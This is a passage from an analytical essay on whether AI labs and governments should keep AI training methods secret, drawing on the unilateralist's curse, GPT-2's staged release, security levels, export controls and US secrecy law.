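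Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their reasoning, adjust their own estimates or defer to a law or a majority vote. If the five laboratories voted, at least three would have to make the mistake, which has a chance of under 1 per cent. Voting on whether to publish a secret is awkward because the voters need to know what they are voting on. The laboratories may not know that the others have the method.

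These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently, which isn't realistic. Their researchers read the same papers, move between the same companies, and may soon rely on the same AI models for advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that when many people consult the same few models before making a judgement, their errors become linked to the models' errors.

Suppose all five laboratories share a single judgement half the time and decide independently otherwise. The next table compares this case with the two extremes.

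| How the laboratories judge | Chance of release if any one can publish | Chance of release by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half the time with one shared judgement | 25% | 5% |
| Always with one shared judgement | 10% | 10% |

Shared judgement therefore weakens the curse, but it also weakens the remedy, because five laboratories that always agree are no better than one, however they vote. In the simulations in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong, while appearing completely certain, about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, that rises to about once in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, to about once in 66.

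Competition can instead push laboratories to publish. A laboratory that expects a rival to publish soon may decide to publish first and take the credit. If five laboratories decide independently, and competition raises each one's chance of releasing the method from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one releases it rises from 41 to 67 per cent. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should therefore not use the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule if others follow it too. A laboratory that follows it alone may give up the benefits of publishing and prevent nothing, so the rule works much better with some kind of agreement, such as the one on centrifuges in 1960 and 1961.

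The biggest objection to the principle of conformity is that many important advances began with people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and also that following their principle might not have made the past better. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this admission as a reason to reject the principle. In their paper, Bostrom and colleagues offer two answers to the objection. Successes may be easier to remember than failures. Past scholars may also have been so deferential to authority that a bias towards acting alone helped to balance this deference, whereas modern science rewards people for being first.

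That second answer is less convincing for AI companies in 2026, because commercial interest now biases them strongly towards secrecy. A company with a profitable training method is unlikely to publish it, even if it wrongly believes that publishing is safe. The curse is a bigger worry for methods with little commercial value and for university researchers, who earn their reputations by publishing.

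Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society already protects itself in many areas. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the danger. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, especially for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three. Unlike a drug candidate, a dangerous method can't be stopped at a later stage once it is published.

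### Withhold, publish or measure first

People who agree that prediction is unreliable draw opposite conclusions about withholding research, mostly because they disagree about the stakes and whom to trust.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, think that AI development on its current course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They therefore want better security for algorithmic secrets, mainly as part of a larger plan that would let governments halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Their position resembles the last column of the table of policies, where the harm is so great that withholding everything is better than relying on even skilled reviewers.

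Bostrom argues that if openness gives every company the same methods, their models will be closer in ability, and the leader will find it harder to pause. Suppose a company needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a lead of a year it can wait and stay ahead, but with a lead of a month a less careful rival would overtake it while it waited. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes a system slower.

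A weakness of this position is that a large enough estimate of harm can justify withholding anything. If a disaster would do a billion units of harm, even a one-in-a-million chance that a method contributes to it outweighs almost any ordinary loss from withholding the method, and nobody can check an estimate that small. Strong secrecy is also burdensome. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the highest levels of protection would involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some companies might need government help to achieve them.

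Supporters of openness expect more harm from secrecy. Their most prominent campaign concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than unpublished methods. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter in which companies including Amazon, AMD and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that such models strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said the resulting rules could protect the largest companies from competitors.

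Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, while AMD sells chips that people use to run open ones. That is a reason not to decide based only on a company's own forecast of harm, though it doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

The better argument for publishing methods is that outsiders notice mistakes. Bostrom points out that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more feedback on its abilities. Outside researchers may therefore improve safety work more than they speed up other work. The record of public attacks on ciphers somewhat supports this.

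Bostrom thinks that sharing safety techniques is clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else, while sharing algorithms and code brings benefits now but could make a later race more dangerous. Companies might therefore be open early and become secretive as very powerful systems approach, on the assumption that most early discoveries would have spread by then anyway. He sees a drawback in this plan, because a company that can stop sharing at any time can't use its openness to prove that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

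Bostrom's article dates from 2017, when the leading companies still published most of their research. What the plan implies for publishing now depends on whether 2026 is still early. Barnett and Scher would say it isn't, since they expect AI to surpass people in every intellectual task in the 2020s or 2030s. Someone who expects that to take longer can agree with Bostrom's whole analysis and still favour publishing today.

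A third group would decide each case on the evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness for trained models, based on careful risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It finds that developers have no common standard for when to release an advanced model openly. Commey suggests that a review could measure, among other things, how long each group would take to find a substitute and how quickly defenders could put a new tool to use.

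This approach makes the best use of waiting, but it is harder to apply to methods than to models. Testers can ask a finished model to do dangerous things and see how well it does them. They have to train models with and without a training method to measure what it adds, preferably at a scale that matters. Scher, who favours restrictions on dangerous research, acknowledges that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting how changes in the inputs to AI development will affect what models can do.

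A laboratory with 1,000 new methods can run large-scale tests on only a few, and it has to choose them by predicting which methods might matter. It still needs a default for the rest. Whether that default should be secrecy or publication depends on how much harm an average untested method is likely to do.

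## Which rules for withholding AI methods cope with wrong predictions?

A laboratory with a thousand methods can't carefully consider each one, so it follows rules. A rule can reduce the number of predictions people have to make, or postpone them until there is more evidence, but it can't eliminate them. Governments have the same problem, and they know less about the methods than companies do and have more power to punish people who publish them.

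### How companies decide

Leading AI companies now mostly keep their architectures secret by default, so they hardly have to predict anything about individual methods. A company only has to guess that publishing would help its rivals more than it would help the company through credit, recruitment and other people's improvements.

Google used to publish its research routinely. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer now. Google DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field.

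The six-month wait is a better rule than the review. A colleague who decides whether a paper is strategic has to make the kind of judgement that conference reviewers make badly. The wait ends even if the colleague was wrong, which limits the harm from withholding a paper unnecessarily. Six months is also a sensible length for protecting a commercial lead, given that DeepSeek matched o1 in a little over four months. But it is too short to learn how much a method matters. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after the transformer paper, and ChatGPT more than five years after it.

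A company that reviews its own papers may also withhold some for the wrong reasons. Former researchers told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind was reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. Outsiders need that kind of result most, and they already check little of the research on AI safety. In a pilot study of ten AI safety papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, but that would still be low.

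Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a company could guard the methods it withholds. They define five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
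| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal sensitivity labels, screening of new staff |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated networks, reviews of what staff publish |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Work only at approved sites, government-style clearances, possibly living quarters on site |

The RAND team deliberately doesn't say which methods deserve which level. It leaves companies to weigh how much harm a method could do, how likely others are to discover it and what competitors are doing. That was probably wise, because most of the 20 experts the team consulted were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research. But it means a company can follow the framework perfectly and still guard the wrong methods.

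The highest levels also require a prediction years in advance, because secure buildings and staff clearances can take that long to arrange. A company has to start before it knows whether it will have a method that warrants them. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. A false alarm at that level therefore seriously hinders research, and it is hard to notice because so few people can test the method.

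### How OpenAI checked its prediction about GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is unusual because the company predicted harm, withheld the model and then looked for evidence of it. In February 2019 it published a paper describing GPT-2 but released only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts.

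OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave research groups at four institutions early access. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on detection alone.

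So the model could do what OpenAI feared, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was using it that way, though it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. The finding is more convincing because secrecy alone wasn't preventing misuse. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released its model, two computer science graduates from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released one of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

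OpenAI correctly predicted a kind of misuse, but was wrong about which model people would misuse and when. In 2024 it reported that covert influence campaigns had used its later models to write posts, though the campaigns hadn't reached many more people as a result.

The staged release coped well with that mistake. OpenAI had promised in February to discuss its policy again within six months, and it could observe the results of each release before making the next. The false alarm lasted nine months. But OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages because the model came in several sizes. A method is harder to release in stages, because a paper that explains half of an idea may let a skilled reader work out the rest. OpenAI had published GPT-2's design from the start, which is partly why the two graduates could copy it.

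### Does any state classify AI methods?

No government has publicly adopted a law that makes AI methods secret wherever people invent them. Governments do classify AI research that they carry out or pay for, and some restrict exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the trained weights of the most advanced closed models but not published methods. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

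Mark and Scher (2025) found in *Governing AI R&D* no standing authority for a US agency to classify AI research in general. They argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because American courts expect Congress itself to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Congress hasn't passed such a law.

China has come closest to a list of AI methods. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, key infrastructure or core government work.

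The ban therefore depends largely on facts that officials can establish, such as which data a company used and who its customers are. Establishing these facts is much easier than predicting whether a training method will matter. But an important new method could escape the ban if its inventors tested it on ordinary data.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and won the right to release their models openly and license them abroad, according to a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). The post appeared six days after the draft, which leaves little time to study what a model's methods could do. If registration is usually that quick, it will burden companies little, and officials will catch few methods they weren't already worried about.

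The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and access to models through online programming interfaces (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Exempting public technology is sensible, because officials can't recall a paper. The four governments that agreed to restrict centrifuge research in 1960 and 1961 likewise classified only new work. But if officials fail to restrict a method before it becomes public, the exemption prevents them from restricting it later. The idea behind looped transformers had been public since 2018, so a rule like this could not have restricted it by the time OpenAI reportedly used it in Astra.

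Any public list also shows rivals what a government thinks is important. China's draft reveals little because its entries, such as models, agents and computing clusters, are so broad. A narrower list would be easier for companies to follow, but rivals could learn more from it about which ideas are worth copying. A secret list would avoid this problem, but researchers who hadn't seen it couldn't follow it.

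### Two American models

Supporters of stronger controls often point to two American laws from the early Cold War. One of them, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets officials stop an inventor from publishing a patent application if they think disclosure would harm national security. A secrecy order, like the one George Davida received for his cipher device, lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. Several thousand orders are in force.

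The Act works poorly for AI because it affects only people who apply for a patent. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret has no reason to apply. Officials would mostly stop inventors who wanted to make their methods public, and would have to judge each application with no more evidence than the inventor had.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes much further. Information about atomic weapons or the production of bomb material is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if that person works at a university and has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Nobody has to predict whether a new idea matters until officials decide whether to release it.

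A rule that keeps a category of methods secret unless officials decide to release them can still fail if those officials are wrong. The law covered the calutron, but officials released it anyway.

Mark and Scher think the Atomic Energy Act is a ready precedent for AI, but they acknowledge that the equipment for AI research is far easier to obtain than the materials for a bomb. Controls on AI would therefore have to rely more on secrecy. Few people outside the weapons and nuclear power industries need to know how to produce bomb material, but hospitals, banks and game designers all use methods for training neural networks. A "born secret" rule for AI would therefore produce far more false alarms than the nuclear rule did.

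### What American courts would require

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the US, probably covers the algorithms used to train and run AI models, because people write them down and explain them to one another. It probably doesn't cover the trained weights, which are instructions to a machine. A law restricting the release of models would therefore be easier to defend than one restricting the publication of methods.

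Their reasoning draws on the case of Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who later counted the broken post-quantum ciphers. In the 1990s he sued the government because he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that the requirement restricted his freedom of speech. An appeals court gave weight to people's ability to read source code, the form in which programmers write. The government changed its rules before the Supreme Court could consider the case, so the decision doesn't bind other courts.

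Courts presume that a "prior restraint", an order that stops someone from publishing, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. Under the test from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

The government met that test at least once, in 1979, when a district court blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. This is the only case in which a court has directly considered the "born secret" rule.

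A forecast about a training method is very unlikely to meet such a strict test. If experts do little better than chance at choosing between two methods, they can't honestly tell a judge that publishing one will surely cause immediate harm. Mark and Scher, who support classifying dangerous research, doubted in 2025 that speculative risks would meet the test, even the risk of human extinction. The government would have a better chance with a working attack on a code that banks use, because the damage would be quick and easy to describe.

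The test would therefore prevent most false alarms but allow many misses. That tradeoff is reasonable if officials are more likely to abuse secrecy than to use it well, but bad if a single published method could do enormous harm. The judges who wrote the test had newspapers in mind, and newspaper stories rarely do irreparable damage.

Mark and Scher also think the government's usual rulemaking process is too slow for AI. The White House can take 90 days to review a draft, the public then normally has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. If each step takes its full time, adding an entry to a list takes about seven or eight months after it is written, longer than DeepSeek took to match o1. Agencies can skip some of these steps for emergencies and military matters, and Congress could exempt an AI agency from more of them. But the comment period is there so people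 can point out mistakes, and an agency that predicts badly needs that help.

Enforcing secrecy can make a leak worse. A prosecutor who charges someone with leaking a secret may have to reveal more of it in court, or at least confirm that the leak was accurate. Officials therefore prefer to deal with many leaks inside their own agencies. The government's attempt to stop *The Progressive*'s article also made the article far more famous.

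### Review under an international halt

Scher considers a much stricter system, in which governments agree to stop the development of superintelligent AI until they know how to do it safely. He lists 28 possible ways for each country to check that the others are obeying, but doesn't say which research they should ban.

Under one rule, organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic would register their research plans with inspectors before starting work. Under another, they would submit their results before publication, and the inspectors would check whether the work broke the agreement. Software could do much of the checking, so reviews might be far quicker than American regulators' reviews of drug trials.

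Scher acknowledges that the effects of research are hard to predict, and the precedents he cites don't remove this difficulty. A committee that reviews a drug trial asks about harm to a known group of patients over a limited period, whereas an AI inspector would have to judge what other people might build with an idea years later. He expects registering plans to mainly prevent researchers from breaking the rules by accident.

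A wrong judgement could also hold back work on safety, because the same method often improves both safety and commercial usefulness. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on people's preferences, partly as a contribution to safety. It developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped to turn language models into products like ChatGPT. An inspector would have had good reason to approve the paper as safety research, but equally good reason to ban it if they had foreseen those products.

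Another of Scher's proposals needs less foresight. Inspectors would check whether the code for training runs on large, monitored groups of chips contained new methods relevant to frontier AI. They would see a method when someone tried to use it at scale, so they wouldn't have to recognise its importance in an early experiment. But the check would cover only chips that governments know about.

Smaller experiments would be hard to police, because many innovations need only a few chips and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group using so few. He guesses that banning the research would still cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law, but he calls this figure speculative. Even if it is right, the remaining researchers could find some methods, and nobody outside would know which.

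Scher also warns that governments could misuse these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Even without deliberate abuse, inspectors who read every plan and result would know more about AI than any single company does, and would need strong reasons not to favour their own country's firms. People who accept Barnett and Scher's view that AI may cause extinction could still think these risks worth taking, but anyone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely would be accepting a serious loss of freedom for little benefit.

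### Six rules and four old cases

Most of these arrangements are versions or mixtures of six simple rules. The next table applies each rule to four cases whose outcomes are known and marks where a rule resembles what happened. The other entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Rule | Calutron, 1950s | Public-key encryption, 1970 | Transformer, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
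| Keep everything secret by default | Correctly withheld | Miss: secret but neglected (happened) | Correctly withheld, at great cost to everyone else | False alarm with no end date |
| Withhold what is on a fixed list | Miss, unless the list covers every way of enriching uranium | Miss: secret but neglected | Miss: a list from 2016 would have named other designs | Correct release |
| Let experts judge each case | Miss (happened) | Miss: secret but neglected | Probably a miss | False alarm |
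| Withhold everything for one year | Miss | No miss: others could have used it from 1971 | Miss | False alarm lasting a year |
| Decide after large-scale results | Miss: officials already had them | No decision for years, because computers were too slow | Probably withheld correctly | False alarm: OpenAI already had the full model |
| Share only with vetted reviewers | Depends on the reviewers | Miss: the NSA knew about it too (happened) | Probably a miss | Short false alarm (close to what happened) |

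"Correctly withheld" means only that the rule would have identified an important method. Withholding the transformer might still have been the wrong decision, because it has done a great deal of good since Google published it.

Secrecy by default seems to do well in the table because all four cases are famous. The table leaves out the many changes to the transformer that made no meaningful difference when Google's researchers tested them, and each of those would have been a false alarm. Secrecy by default also concentrates power. If every leading company hides everything, universities and small companies fall behind, and fewer people can check what the leaders say about their own systems. It also hides ideas from people who would know what to do with them, as happened at GCHQ.

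A fixed list works best when it defines methods by their purpose. Officials who list particular techniques have to know which ones will matter, but a list covering every way of making bomb material would have included the calutron even if no one had foreseen its importance. Governments could use this approach for AI methods with a narrow and obviously dangerous use, such as designing pathogens. They can't use it for the transformer or for a method that halves the cost of training, because such methods serve almost every purpose.

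Expert review does badly in the table, but it has had at least one notable success. Early in the Second World War, before the United States had a bomb project, Leo Szilard persuaded other physicists to withhold some of their results. Quist, whose history Mark and Scher cite, thinks the most important was a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much this mistake set Germany back.

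The physicists succeeded under favourable conditions. They knew which country they were worried about, they understood what its scientists were trying to do, and their secret had to last only as long as the war. The officials who released the calutron designs had to judge what any country might want at any time in the future. A review panel for AI methods would face a problem closer to the officials', but could make it easier by asking about particular groups. The Los Alamos scientists who asked in 1982 what kind of country might choose calutrons gave a much better answer than those who asked whether calutrons were any good.

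A time limit handles false alarms best, because the withholding ends without anybody having to admit a mistake. It would also have helped GCHQ, since even a five-year limit would have released Ellis's proof in January 1975, 17 months before Diffie and Hellman presented the same idea. But a time limit doesn't help with a method that becomes important long after the limit expires. Iraq's programme came to light 35 years after the United States published the design of its calutron plant, and no company would accept a delay that long.

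Waiting for large-scale results is the most promising rule for AI, because a method's value often becomes clear only at large scale. A laboratory that postponed its decision on the transformer until it had run larger tests would have seen a much bigger advantage over the LSTM. Large tests are expensive, though, so a laboratory can apply the rule to only a few methods. The tests also show only how well a method works, not who would want it, which is what officials misjudged about the calutron.

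Vetted reviewers can help with that second question if they know things that the laboratory doesn't. The groups that studied GPT-2 included specialists who could judge how extremists might use it. GCHQ shared public-key encryption with the NSA, whose staff did much the same work and also made little of it. A company that picks reviewers from its own field may therefore find that they share its opinion. The reviewers also gain knowledge that the public lacks, so they need to be independent of the company and free to say publicly that they disagree with it, even if they can't explain the method.

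A laboratory could combine these rules by withholding each new method for a few months, testing the most promising ones at scale, asking outsiders about the doubtful ones, and publishing the rest when the time is up. This would have kept the GPT-2 false alarm short and given Google a reasonable chance of recognising the transformer's importance. It would probably still have led to the calutron's release, unless an outsider had considered that a country with plenty of oil money and spare electricity might use it without needing to make a profit.
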